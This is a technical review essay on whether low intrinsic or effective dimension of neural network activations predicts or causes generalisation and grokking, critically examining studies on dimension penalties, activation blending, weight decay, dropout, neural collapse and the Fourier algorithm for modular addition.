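The two experiments are not closely comparable, since Konz and Mazurowski trained on at most 1,750 images and used a different estimator. The images stay the same throughout the CIFAR runs, so the fall in PID there must come from the networks. It is unclear whether the lower PID means that they extract fewer useful features. Very strong regularisation might distort every layer, in which case the lower PID would be another effect of the damage and would not explain it.

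### The ratio of peak to last-layer dimension

Brown and colleagues use the ratio PID/LLID to measure how far a network reduces the dimension between its peak and its last layer. In their experiments, a higher ratio correlated with better validation accuracy.

In an invented example, a weakly regularised network has a PID of 60 and an LLID of 12, a ratio of 5. Moderate regularisation lowers these to 57 and 10, which raises the ratio to 5.7. Excessive regularisation lowers them to 32 and 8, and the ratio falls to 4. The excessively regularised network would rank first by lowest LLID but ranks last by highest ratio. The ratio can therefore rise and then fall with validation accuracy, whereas the LLID only falls as regularisation increases.

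The ratio also treats equal percentage changes in PID and LLID as cancelling out, which nothing in the theory requires. For example, a network with a PID of 40 and an LLID of 10 scores the same as one with a PID of 80 and an LLID of 20. Brown and colleagues first introduce the ratio in their results and check it only on the networks that show the separate correlations for PID and LLID. If accuracy rises with PID and falls with LLID, the ratio is likely to track accuracy well on those same networks. Its success there summarises the experiment well, but testing the ratio would require other networks.

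*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) measured effective dimension by the participation ratio in 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 families. The logarithm of the ratio of last-layer to first-layer dimension had a correlation of −0.65 with ImageNet accuracy, or −0.71 after adjusting for the number of parameters. Networks that compressed more tended to be more accurate, which agrees with the pattern in PID/LLID.

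In the last layer alone, by contrast, more accurate networks tended to have a higher effective dimension, with a correlation of 0.50, or 0.67 after the same adjustment. Since these networks also showed stronger compression from the first layer to the last, they must have started from a higher effective dimension in the first layer.

In eleven networks that Yadav trained on CIFAR-10, the last layer's effective dimension was 1.9 in the least accurate network (84.0%) and 4.2 in the most accurate (95.3%). This need not contradict Brown and colleagues, because for tightly clustered classes the participation ratio reflects how the clusters are arranged, while TwoNN reflects the shape of each cluster. Ten equally spaced clusters would give a participation ratio of 9. A better classifier may spread its classes more evenly, and TwoNN could fall at the same time if each cluster became thinner. The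 claim that low dimension signals generalisation is therefore definite only if it specifies the estimator.

### Predictions and later tests

If the view is right, then among networks that fit the same training data equally well, those with a lower LLID should be more accurate, until the PID starts to drop. This should also hold for regularisers and architectures not used in the CIFAR experiments. The small transformers that Brown and colleagues trained on modular division fit this prediction, since those that grokked reached much lower LLIDs than those that did not. If the account of rich early layers is also right, regularising only the late layers should help. Brown and colleagues call for techniques that treat early and late layers differently in this way.

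Estimating the dimension doesn't require labels, so the view would be most useful where labels are scarce. Anyone with a labelled validation set can measure accuracy directly.

Two studies from 2026 found the predicted correlation in much larger networks, using other estimators. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured image networks that other groups had trained, mostly from the ConvNeXt family, in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*. Networks with a lower local dimension had higher ImageNet accuracy. The correlation weakened as the dimension was estimated from larger neighbourhoods. It also held across 51 networks from four families, though it was slightly weaker.

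Larger networks and networks trained on more images also had a lower local dimension. In one comparison, the dimension's correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was −0.76. Larger networks and datasets also improve accuracy, so the dimension may only have been a proxy for scale. These comparisons did not hold training accuracy equal either.

In *IdEst*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) studied 33 self-supervised networks. Nearly all learn from images without labels, while some learn from images paired with text. Researchers usually judge such networks by freezing their weights and training a single linear layer on their activations to predict labels. The rank correlation between that layer's accuracy and the dimension was about −0.8 on each of four datasets. Mordacq and colleagues estimated the dimension from the length of the shortest tree connecting all the points,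 partly because TwoNN fails when points are very evenly spaced. For a ResNet-50, estimating the dimension took 2.1 minutes, while training the linear layer took 64.5 minutes.

They also tried using the dimension to choose training settings. For each setting, they trained several networks with different values and kept the network with the lowest dimension. The table gives the results for three self-supervised methods, VICReg, DINO and I-JEPA.

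| Method and setting varied | ImageNet accuracy, worst to best (%) | Accuracy of lowest-dimension network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg, weight decay | 37.5–69.1 | 67.1 |
| VICReg, learning rate | 62.2–66.5 | 62.3 |
| VICReg, variance coefficient | 65.5–67.2 | 65.5 |
| DINO, learning rate | 63.6–69.1 | 64.7 |
| DINO, student temperature | 48.4–67.8 | 65.6 |
| DINO, teacher temperature | 61.2–67.5 | 67.5 |
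| I-JEPA, learning rate | 61.9–66.4 | 66.4 |
| I-JEPA, target size | 49.0–66.4 | 66.4 |
| I-JEPA, context size | 61.3–66.5 | 66.0 |

In the three rows where a bad value lowered performance by nearly twenty points or more, the lowest-dimension network was always close to the best. In the rows where all the networks were reasonably good, the lowest-dimension network was sometimes the best and sometimes the worst or nearly the worst. Picking the lowest-dimension network therefore avoided very bad networks but was unreliable for choosing among similar ones. This may also be why dimension failed to separate the fifty near-identical VGG-16 networks.

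The weight decay row is the closest to Brown and colleagues' experiment. In that row, the network with the lowest dimension was two points below the best. A rival method, RankMe, selects the network with the highest effective rank, which was the best one. As in Yadav's data, a linear measure worked in the opposite direction from a measure of intrinsic dimension.

The prediction can fail in regression, where a network outputs continuous quantities instead of class labels. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, trained networks on tasks such as imitating the movements of simulated robots, and measured the last layer with TwoNN. Stronger weight decay lowered its dimension, as it had in ResNet-18. But test error was high once the dimension fell below that of the target outputs. For one robot with six motor commands,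 this threshold was about 5.3.

Above the threshold, the best last-layer dimension depended on the amount and quality of the data. With few examples or noisy targets, test error was lowest when the dimension was close to that of the targets, so reducing a higher dimension helped. With plenty of clean data, test error kept falling as the dimension rose, so a low dimension was a sign of worse generalisation.

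This does not strictly refute Brown and colleagues, because training error also rose as the dimension fell, so the networks did not fit their training data equally well. But it does show that in regression, unlike classification, the dimension can be too low to fit the targets. A smooth function cannot map a surface onto one of higher dimension, so a network whose last layer has fewer dimensions than the targets cannot produce all of them. Class labels are a finite set, so ten tight clusters are enough to represent ten classes. That would explain how weight decay and dropout could keep lowering the LLID of ResNet-18 while its training accuracy stayed close to perfect.

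## The view that a fall in dimension helps to cause grokking

If a fall in the dimension of a network's activations helps to cause grokking, forcing the dimension down should make the network generalise sooner, and keeping it up should delay generalisation. In 2026, *How to Tame Grokking*, by Maksim Kazanskii, used a penalty to lower the dimension, while Truong and colleagues tried to stop it from falling by blending the activations of different examples. Both studies used linear measures of dimension, so their results do not directly concern the intrinsic dimension that TwoNN estimates.

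### A penalty on dimension

A network can fit its training data in many ways. Kazanskii supposes that most of them spread information over many weak directions in the space of activations, whereas an algorithm for modular addition needs only a few strong ones. If so, penalising the weak directions would rule out many memorising solutions and make the network more likely to find the algorithm.

The penalty uses the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ of a layer's covariance matrix. For a target dimension k, it is all the variance outside the top k directions:

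P = λₖ₊₁ + … + λₙ

If a layer has variances of 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the target is 2, the penalty P is 2. Training minimises the usual loss plus c times the sum of P over the hidden layers. The coefficient c is zero at first, so that the network can fit its training data freely. In the main experiments on addition, c starts to rise at step 2,000 and reaches 1 after another 333 steps, following half a cosine wave.

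Kazanskii tested the penalty on addition and division modulo 97 and on composing permutations of five objects, always training on 30% of the table. The networks were a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a stack of fully connected layers, with four hidden layers of 128 units, and a two-layer transformer of width 32. Both were larger for the permutation task. A run counted as having grokked once it kept perfect training accuracy and more than 99.9% test accuracy for 100 steps.

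| Network and task | Mean grokking step without penalty | With penalty | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, addition | 362,100 | 6,900 | 52.5× |
| MLP, division | 330,900 | 8,400 | 39.4× |
| MLP, permutations | 300,200 | 12,800 | 23× |
| Transformer, addition | 66,400 | 33,000 | 2.0× |
| Transformer, division | 89,400 | 48,700 | 1.8× |
| Transformer, permutations | 72,600 | 48,900 | 1.5× |

The figures with the penalty come from the best settings for each task, chosen on the same test data. The MLP without the penalty also had fairly weak weight decay, with a coefficient of 0.1. Raising the coefficient to 1, with no penalty on dimension, reduced the mean grokking step on addition to 27,200. Grokking with the penalty was therefore 52 times faster than with weak weight decay, but only about four times faster than with well-chosen weight decay. Even the fourfold difference may be an overstatement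 for a typical run, because the five runs with strong weight decay had a standard deviation of 43,900 steps. This is possible only if one of them took more than 80,000 steps and the other four averaged about 13,000 or fewer.

Still, the penalty clearly helps some networks grok. At the weaker weight decay, MLPs with layers of 32 or 64 units never grokked addition within 500,000 steps without the penalty, but all ten runs with it did, after about 20,000 steps on average.

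### Changing the target and the starting time

If lower dimension speeds up generalisation, a tighter target should have a stronger effect, at least until the network has too few directions left for the task. Kazanskii tried seven targets on the MLP, with ten runs each. The table gives the mean grokking step and its standard deviation in thousands of steps. Where some runs failed to grok, the number that did is in brackets, and each failure counts as 500,000 steps.

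| Target dimension | Addition | Division | Permutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.0 ± 16.3 | 81.1 ± 154.3 (9) | 209.3 ± 216.1 (7) |
| 4 | 17.6 ± 20.5 | 62.3 ± 154.0 (9) | 183.8 ± 221.2 (7) |
| 8 | 15.2 ± 24.3 | 64.8 ± 110.8 | 176.6 ± 189.6 (9) |
| 16 | 7.0 ± 1.5 | 37.1 ± 41.0 | 176.5 ± 182.2 (9) |
| 32 | 8.0 ± 2.7 | 19.5 ± 15.5 | 217.2 ± 216.4 (7) |
| 48 | 14.5 ± 18.1 | 61.9 ± 154.1 (9) | 176.5 ± 198.4 (8) |
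| 64 | 7.0 ± 1.3 | 60.9 ± 154.5 (9) | 181.3 ± 198.3 (9) |

Kazanskii names 64 as the best target for addition and describes targets of 8 or less as slower and less stable. But a target of 16 was as fast as 64, and 48 was nearly as slow as 8. A few slow runs probably account for the results where the standard deviation exceeds the mean. For example, nine runs near 7,500 steps and one near 84,000 would produce the figures for a target of 8. In a separate set of five runs, that target gave a mean of 6,700 steps, compared with 5,900 for a target of 64. So there is little evidence that tight targets slow a typical MLP run on addition.

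It is more surprising that loose targets work so well. A target of 64 leaves half of the layer's directions free and penalises only the weaker half. Kazanskii's explanation is that the network needs to lose excess directions, not reach a particular number. That is possible, but the different targets did lead to different dimensions. The effective dimension of the last hidden layer dropped sharply when the penalty began, then recovered, and it stayed higher for larger targets. Test accuracy nevertheless rose at about the same time across targets. If the dimension itself determines when a network generalises, the networks with fewer directions should have generalised sooner, unless all of them had already fallen below some threshold.

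Wider transformers provide better evidence that a target can be too tight. With a target of 4, the penalty roughly halved the number of steps before grokking at width 32. At width 64 only two of five runs grokked within 200,000 steps, and at width 128 only one did, although every run at these widths grokked without the penalty. Kazanskii suggests that the target may need retuning as the width increases.

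The penalty's starting time also matters. For the MLP on addition, the mean grokking step was 21,900 when the penalty started at step 500, about 7,000 to 8,000 when it started at step 2,000 or 4,000, and 25,500 when it started at step 16,000. Kazanskii infers a critical window after the network begins to form useful features and before its memorised solution becomes rigid. Some of the rise for late starts is unavoidable, since a penalty that starts at step 16,000 cannot cause grokking at step 7,000. The best starting time also varied too much to support a single window. For the MLP on division it was step 1,000, and for the transformer it was step 1,000 on addition, 8,000 on division and 16,000 on permutations.

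### Dimension, scale or optimisation

The penalty depends on the size of the activations as well as their dimension. In the layer with variances of 5, 3, 1 and 1, halving all the activations divides each variance by four, so the penalty falls from 2 to 0.5, but the participation ratio remains 2.8. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by making its activations smaller. Each hidden layer of Kazanskii's MLP ends in layer normalisation, which brings every vector to a standard length. In its usual form, however, layer normalisation then multiplies each unit by a learned factor, so the network can still make its activations smaller by shrinking these factors.

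Smaller activations in the last hidden layer mean smaller scores for the possible labels, unless the output weights grow to compensate. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) showed that the size of these scores has a large effect on grokking. Truong trained two-layer MLPs on modular addition while holding the total size of the weights fixed. Making that size 15% larger made grokking take 3.4 times as long. Truong then kept the larger weights but divided the scores by a constant before computing the loss. Restoring the scores to their original size removed 83% of the extra delay for addition modulo 59 and 89% for addition modulo 97. The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed.

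The dimension penalty could speed up grokking in the same way, by keeping the scores small. Kazanskii did not run a control that held the size of the scores fixed.

Another possible explanation involves the optimiser. Once a network has fitted its training data, the gradient of the ordinary loss is small, so even a weak penalty may determine most of the gradient. AdamW rescales gradients by their typical size, so even small ones can produce sizeable steps. This could explain why a target of 64, which leaves less variance to penalise, works about as well as a target of 16. One result also suggests that the penalty interacts with the optimiser. GrokFast, a method that amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient, led to grokking in all five runs on its own but in none when combined with the dimension penalty.

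Studies that constrain the length of activations have the same problem of scale. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, trained small transformers 960 times on modular arithmetic. In four matched settings with weight decay, forcing every hidden vector to length one made the successful runs grok 8 to 37 times sooner. The constraint changes the size of the scores without limiting the number of directions, so Hampton and colleagues do not attribute the speed-up to geometry alone. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) attributes a similar speed-up, reported by Yıldırım, to the size of the weights.

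In a separate comparison of 20 runs, Hampton and colleagues measured the effective dimension of the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input symbols. After 50,000 passes through the training data, this dimension was 80.2 in a fast configuration built around the length constraint and 22.9 in the slow baseline. Fast grokking therefore does not require low-dimensional embeddings. The result does not refute Kazanskii, whose penalty leaves out the embeddings, because the hidden layers of the fast networks could still have had a low dimension.

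Experiments with penalties on the weights give some indirect support to the causal view. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) replaces ordinary weight decay with a rule that shrinks a matrix's singular values instead of its overall size. In preliminary experiments on modular addition, this sharply lowered the effective rank of some attention weights and improved grokking when training data were scarce. But *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) found that grokking also occurs with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours weights that are mostly zero rather than matrices of low rank. Low rank may be just one of several kinds of simplicity that help when they suit the task.

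### A collapse long before grokking

Kazanskii writes that the effective dimension of the unpenalised MLP stays high for most of training and then collapses near the grokking step. The measured times don't seem to fit this description. Kazanskii dates the collapse to the first step at which the effective dimension of the last hidden layer falls below half its initial value. In the four unpenalised runs that grokked, this happened at step 19,100 on average, and grokking came at step 283,400.

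Both descriptions can be right if the dimension falls more than once. An early drop from the value at random initialisation would be recorded as the collapse, and a later drop near grokking would not. The dimension might also dip below half briefly and then recover. In either case, Kazanskii's finding that the collapse always comes before grokking applies to the early drop and does not show whether the later drop comes before generalisation. If the dimension stayed low after the early drop, the networks spent more than 260,000 steps in a compressed state without generalising.

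With the penalty, the collapse came at about step 3,800 and grokking followed 2,000 to 3,000 steps later. Kazanskii takes the shorter gap to mean that compression and generalisation have become more tightly linked. However, the penalty forces the dimension down, so the timing of the collapse mostly reflects when the penalty took effect. The gap would also shrink if the penalty lowered the dimension and separately sped up grokking.

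### Blending activations to delay grokking

Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer of width 128 ten times on 20% of the addition table modulo 97, and tracked the normalised spectral entropy of the last layer's activations. They defined grokking as reaching 99% test accuracy, which happened at step 14,360 on average. By the grokking step, the entropy had fallen from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609, which corresponds to a fall in effective rank from about 44 to 19. In every run, a drop in entropy of more than 0.05 within a span of 1,000 steps preceded grokking, by 1,020 steps on average.

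To test whether the drop matters, they trained ten more networks with blended activations. The blended vector for each example is 90% its own activations and 10% those of the next example in the batch:

z̃ᵢ = 0.9zᵢ + 0.1zᵢ₊₁

The network has to predict the correct label for example i from both zᵢ and z̃ᵢ, and the training loss is the average of the two prediction losses. Truong and colleagues expected the blending to keep the variance from concentrating in a few directions. All ten networks still grokked, but later, at step 19,420 on average. The paper reports a delay of 5,020 steps, although the means with and without blending differ by 5,060. The evidence for a delay is modest (p = 0.044, one-sided test).

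Blending could also have changed the size of the weights, so Truong and colleagues repeated the experiment while rescaling the weights to match their usual size throughout training. Of the 30 networks, 28 grokked, at step 22,664 on average, a delay of 8,304 steps (p = 0.00005). They conclude that the fall in entropy, not the growth of the weights, is the main driver of grokking in this setting.

This conclusion has a problem, because blending does not directly raise the entropy. If the examples in a batch are in random order, the covariance matrix of the blended vectors is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 times the original one, so all the variances shrink by the same factor and the entropy stays the same. Blending can affect the entropy only by changing what the network learns. The output layer must also work despite interference from other examples, which may slow learning for reasons unrelated to dimension.

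Matching the total size of the weights does not solve this problem or keep the size of the scores constant. In Truong's later experiments with MLPs, moving some of that size from the embeddings to the output layer changed the grokking step by a factor of up to 2.2, even though the total stayed constant. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that blending may alter the gradients and AdamW's running averages, so they call their evidence interventional rather than fully causal.

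### The threshold of 0.609

Truong and colleagues propose that a network generalises after its entropy falls below a threshold of 0.609. This number is the average entropy of the ten runs at the grokking step, and the individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Since the entropy was falling steadily, the runs with values above the average grokked before they crossed the threshold. In a repeat of the experiment with five runs, three also grokked before crossing it, at entropies of 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654. A threshold of 0.654 would fit all the runs, but some of them would then have crossed it well before they generalised.

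The lead of 1,020 steps is ambiguous too. In the main text it runs from the rapid drop in entropy to grokking, but in an appendix it runs from the crossing of 0.609, at about step 13,340, to grokking. These are different events, and the crossing cannot come first in every run.

Truong and colleagues describe the entropy of the blended networks as staying above the threshold, yet all ten networks grokked. If the description is right, a network can generalise without crossing the threshold, which is a further difficulty for the causal view. Perhaps blending only slowed the fall in entropy. That would fit the causal view better, but it would also be expected if blending slowed learning in general.

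The entropy at the grokking step also depends on the task. It averaged 0.589 for multiplication and subtraction modulo 97, and 0.655 for permutations of five objects. Truong and colleagues accept that the threshold must be estimated separately for each task.

They also use the distance from the threshold to forecast how many steps remain before grokking. With entropy H, the fitted formula is

remaining steps = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

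The formula gives about 9,700 steps remaining before grokking at an entropy of 0.75, and about 4,700 at 0.70. It accounts for 54% of the variation in the remaining time. Truong and colleagues report an average error of 4.1% for forecasts made one step before grokking, but at that point predicting that grokking is about to happen would be almost exactly right. They also report an average of 12,370 steps of advance warning. They count the warning from the first forecast that comes within 20% of the true grokking step, which nobody could identify until the run was over.

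Entropy accounted for about half of the variation in the remaining time, compared with 7% for the size of the weights. The comparison leaves out another obvious predictor, the number of steps already taken. Entropy and remaining time both fall as training goes on, so some of the correlation would arise even if neither affected the other.

Measurements of weights also give reason to doubt that generalisation requires compression. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) trained MLPs on addition modulo 59 with the total size of the weights fixed at different values. At the smallest size, test accuracy levelled off near 99%, but the effective rank of the embedding weights was still about 42 after 200,000 steps. At the next size up, the network generalised fully and the rank fell to about 12. A network can therefore reach near-perfect accuracy without compressing its embeddings much, though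 the activations in later layers may behave differently.

### Compression without generalisation

Truong and colleagues trained an MLP on addition modulo 41. It compressed its activations much further than their transformers did, but it never generalised. It fitted its training data within 500 steps, and its entropy then fell from 0.76 to 0.15. In a layer of 128 units, that would be a fall in effective rank from about 40 to 2. Test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. A one-layer transformer on the same task grokked at about step 1,600.

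A fall in entropy is not sufficient for grokking. The MLP's entropy must have passed through the range in which the transformers generalised before reaching its very low final value, but the MLP did not generalise at either stage. It may have lost directions it needed by the end, but that would not explain why it failed to generalise earlier.

The two networks also differed in what their remaining directions represented. Networks can solve modular addition with waves, the sines and cosines of multiples of the angle 2π(a + b)/p, where a and b are the inputs and p is the modulus. In the transformers trained modulo 97, Truong and colleagues took the ten directions with the most variance and correlated the activations along each one with all 96 waves. They then averaged each direction's best correlation, a measure they call Fourier alignment. It was 0.115 at the start, about what chance would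 produce when picking the best of 96 waves on 512 examples, and had risen to 0.62 by the grokking step. In the MLP, the highest correlation with any relevant wave was 0.052.

In five transformer runs, Fourier alignment and entropy had an average correlation of −0.82 before grokking. Any two quantities that change steadily in opposite directions over training will have a strong negative correlation, so this does not show that one causes the other. But together with the MLP result, it suggests that generalisation depends more on which directions the network keeps than on how many. Truong and colleagues could not separate these two factors experimentally, because Fourier alignment and entropy changed together during training.

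They suggest that the MLP failed because it lacks the attention that helps transformers learn waves. Architecture alone cannot be the reason, because many MLPs grok. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, all five runs of a four-layer MLP grokked addition modulo 97 when trained on 20% of the table. In another MLP that grokked, five frequencies accounted for 75% of the variation in the embeddings, so MLPs can learn waves too. Truong got two-layer MLPs to grok at moduli from 43 to 113, and Kazanskii's MLPs also grokked.

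Training settings are a more likely reason for the failure. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, a four-layer MLP grokked in all three runs with a weight decay coefficient of 0.001, but in none with 0.00001 or 0.002. Truong and colleagues' MLP might also have generalised with different settings. Compression would still not be sufficient for generalisation, because their MLP compressed without generalising.

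This counterexample does not rule out the weaker claim that compression contributes to grokking. A fall in dimension might help only a network that is already forming useful features. This would also fit the harm that Kazanskii saw from some very early penalties.

### Controls that would isolate dimension

The simplest improvement to Kazanskii's experiment would be to divide the penalty by the layer's total variance. The network could then reduce the penalty only by concentrating its variance in fewer directions, not by shrinking all its activations. Setting the target to zero would be a useful comparison, because the original penalty then becomes a penalty on total variance. If that sped up grokking just as much, the number of directions probably wouldn't matter. Dividing the scores by a constant, as Truong did, could keep their size the same with and without the penalty.

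Truong trained a network until it had fitted its data, then made four exact copies and continued training each under different conditions. The same design could be used with one of Kazanskii's networks. Some copies would receive the dimension penalty, and others would receive a penalty on randomly chosen directions, scaled to change the weights by the same amount. If the dimension penalty then worked better, it would be hard to attribute the advantage to larger optimiser steps or a lucky starting point.

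The opposite test would be to hold the effective dimension up directly, for instance by penalising any drop below its value just after memorisation, and to check that it stayed up. If networks still grokked on time, the fall in dimension would not be necessary for grokking. If grokking came late or not at all, the penalty might have blocked the waves themselves, since a network that puts most of its variance into a few waves has a low effective dimension. An experimenter could rule this out by letting the waves form and adding variance in other directions that the output layer ignores. This would keep the dimension high and leave the algorithm intact, and if the causal view is right, grokking should still come later than usual.

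## The view that low dimension is a by-product of regularisation and of the learned algorithm

A fall in dimension could accompany generalisation without contributing to it. Weight decay and dropout tend to weaken a network's minor directions whatever the task, and they can improve accuracy in other ways. An algorithm that solves the task may need fewer directions than a table of memorised answers, so low dimension may result from learning that algorithm. If low dimension is only a by-product, reducing the dimension by some other means should bring no particular benefit.

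### How weight decay lowers rank

A matrix stretches space by different factors along perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. For a single matrix, the sum of squared weights equals the sum of squared singular values, so weight decay pulls each singular value toward zero in proportion to its size. The pull weakens as the singular value shrinks and does not bring it to exactly zero.

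Weight decay acts differently on a product of two matrices. Suppose that two numbers have to multiply to 9. Half the sum of their squares is 41 for 9 and 1, but only 9 for 3 and 3. Equal factors are the cheapest, and the lowest cost is the product itself, not its square. The same holds for matrices. If ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A, then over all pairs with ABᵀ = W,

min ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) = s₁ + s₂ + … + sᵣ

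where the s are the singular values of W. Their sum is the nuclear norm. A penalty on it pulls equally hard on every singular value, however small, so it can remove the weak ones completely.

Suppose that the product has to approximate a matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.2, and the weight decay coefficient λ is 0.5. For a target value t, training then minimises

½(s − t)² + λs

The solution is s = t − λ, or zero if t is smaller than λ. The singular values become 2.5, 0.5 and 0, so the rank drops from three to two. With a single matrix, the second term would be ½λs² and the solution would be s = t/(1 + λ), which gives 2, 0.67 and 0.13. All three values shrink by a third, so the rank stays at three.

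Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove more generally that for any differentiable loss that depends on A and B only through their product, weight decay and a nuclear norm penalty have matching local minima, up to a limit on rank set by the shapes of A and B. In an idealised version of training with very small steps, the two penalties also become equal exponentially fast as long as the weights stay bounded, so the pressure towards low rank begins long before training has converged.

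Transformers contain such products in their attention layers, which multiply "key" and "query" matrices to set how much one token draws on another. Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay substantially lowered the rank of these products, and that the lower rank could harm language models. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a weight decay coefficient of 1 roughly halved the rank of the key-query product, while the common default of 0.1 left it nearly full. Weight decay can therefore lower rank whether or not it improves performance.

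Suppose that in a linear network, B produces the hidden activations and A maps them to the output. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance one, the variances of the hidden activations equal the singular values of the product of A and B. In the example, these variances would be 3, 1 and 0.2 with negligible weight decay, and 2.5, 0.5 and 0 with a weight decay coefficient of 0.5. The participation ratio would fall from 1.76 to 1.38.

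A nonlinear function between the two matrices breaks the exact equality. Normalisation can also weaken the effect. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* points out that where normalisation cancels the overall size of a weight matrix, ordinary weight decay changes only that size and not the balance between singular values. The result also depends on which matrix is measured. In *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025), the rank of the embedding matrix hardly changed during training with weight decay, but the rank of its product with the next weight matrix fell, as the theory would suggest.

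### The penalty hidden in dropout

Dropout has no explicit penalty, but averaging over its random zeros produces one. Consider a linear readout whose output is Σwⱼhⱼ, where hⱼ is the activation of unit j and wⱼ its outgoing weight. The random factor by which dropout multiplies each hⱼ, either 0 or 1/(1 − p), has mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p). The expected squared error for a target y is therefore the ordinary squared error plus the variance that dropout adds to the output:

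(y − Σwⱼhⱼ)² + [p/(1 − p)] Σwⱼ²hⱼ²

Over a dataset, the penalty on each unit is the product of p/(1 − p), the sum of its squared activations, and its squared outgoing weight. In the CIFAR sweeps, p/(1 − p) ranges from about 0.05 at the weakest dropout to 4 at the strongest.

This penalty favours redundancy. With p = 0.5, a unit with activation 2 and outgoing weight 1 adds 2 to the output and 4 to the penalty. Two units with activation 2 and weight ½ produce the same output with a penalty of 2. Copying a strong feature across many units lowers the penalty, but it leaves fewer units for weak features. Dropout can therefore reduce the number of independent directions while every unit stays active.

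*On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (2018) showed that dropout tends to even out the weights of the hidden units in linear networks with one hidden layer. With n hidden units, the lowest penalty for a given overall matrix is p/((1 − p)n) times the square of its nuclear norm. For n = 6 and p = 0.5, the best approximation to the matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.2 has singular values 2.5, 0.5 and 0, as with weight decay. The effect weakens as the layer widens. With 512 units, dropout would subtract only about 0.008 from each singular value, leaving all three above zero.

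Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, extended the analysis to linear networks of any depth. In these networks, a multiple of the squared nuclear norm is a lower bound on the dropout penalty, and a network attains it only if the penalty is spread evenly over its paths. If the largest singular value of the target exceeds the second by a wide enough margin, they can identify the best solution exactly. This condition is strict enough that the solution keeps only one direction.

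These proofs cover linear networks trained with squared error. The readout formula also holds for the last layer of a deep nonlinear network if the loss is squared error and the dropout is in that layer, but it does not determine how the earlier layers adapt. Brown and colleagues placed dropout between the blocks of a ResNet-18, a setting far outside what the theorems cover. The linear theory makes their result unsurprising, but it does not prove that dropout must lower the intrinsic dimension of such a network.

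### Weakened directions and the two kinds of estimate

The participation ratio changes as soon as one direction shrinks relative to the others. If points fill a square evenly and one side shrinks to half its length, the variance along that side falls to a quarter and the participation ratio drops from 2 to 1.47. TwoNN still gives about 2. With 10,000 points, the side would have to shrink to roughly a ten-thousandth of its original length before the cloud began to look like a line, because only then would its width be comparable to the gaps between neighbours.

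In higher dimensions neighbours are much farther apart, so TwoNN's estimate falls sooner as a direction shrinks. When 10,000 points fill a ten-dimensional cube, a typical point's nearest neighbour is about two-fifths of a side length away. A direction needs to shrink only moderately before its whole spread is smaller than this distance. Brown and colleagues recorded last-layer dimensions mostly between about 8 and 16 in their transformers, so regularisation could have lowered their estimates by weakening some directions without removing any.

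### Neural collapse

Classifiers trained well past fitting their data often undergo neural collapse, in which the last-layer activations of each class gather at one point and the points for different classes become equally far apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Truong and colleagues credit Papyan and colleagues with documenting this in 2020. The differences between two photographs of cats do not help a network output "cat", so training can remove them from the last layer without losing accuracy on the training set.

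When activations collapse fully, each class becomes a single point and the intrinsic dimension is zero, although the participation ratio is one less than the number of classes. If the clusters all shrink evenly, however, the TwoNN estimate stays the same until the points in each cluster coincide. The last-layer dimension falls during collapse only if the clusters become thinner in some directions than in others.

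Neural collapse could therefore produce a low last-layer dimension as a side effect of prolonged training, whether or not the labels are correct. A network that had memorised random labels could also gather its training examples into one point per label. Collapse on the training data would then not be evidence of generalisation, although measuring dimension on validation data might still distinguish a network that generalises from one that has memorised its labels.

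Collapse cannot explain the low effective dimensions in grokking. Addition modulo 97 has 97 possible answers, so fully collapsed activations would have an effective rank of 96. Truong and colleagues found an effective rank of about 19 at the grokking step. On the by-product view, a value that low must come from the algorithm that the network learned.

### The Fourier algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how small transformers perform modular addition. The network converts each number a into an angle, 2πja/p, where p is the modulus and j a whole number called the frequency. It represents the angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. To add a and b, it adds their angles using identities such as

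cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A full turn of the circle leads back to the start, so the angle for a + b is the same as the angle for its remainder. The network then gives each possible answer c a score that is a sum over its frequencies:

score(c) = Σⱼ cos(2πj(a + b − c)/p)

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would be enough in principle, but for p = 97 the right answer would score only 0.002 higher than the next best. Answers next to each other on one circle can be far apart on another, so using several frequencies widens the margin.

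A network that uses k frequencies needs 2k coordinates to represent the result, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. As a + b increases from 0 to p, the activations trace a closed curve that spans 2k linear dimensions. With five frequencies of equal amplitude, the participation ratio is 10.

Memorising the training pairs takes many more directions than computing the answers with the learned algorithm. A linear readout can assign arbitrary scores to N pairs only if their N activation vectors are linearly independent. Training on 30% of the table modulo 97 gives about 2,800 pairs, but a layer of 128 units can have at most 128 independent activation vectors. Correct classification only requires the right answer to have the highest score, which takes fewer directions, but nearly all 128 are still useful for memorisation. Replacing the memorised table with the algorithm therefore lowers the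 effective dimension, which fits the correlation Truong and colleagues found between spectral entropy and Fourier alignment.

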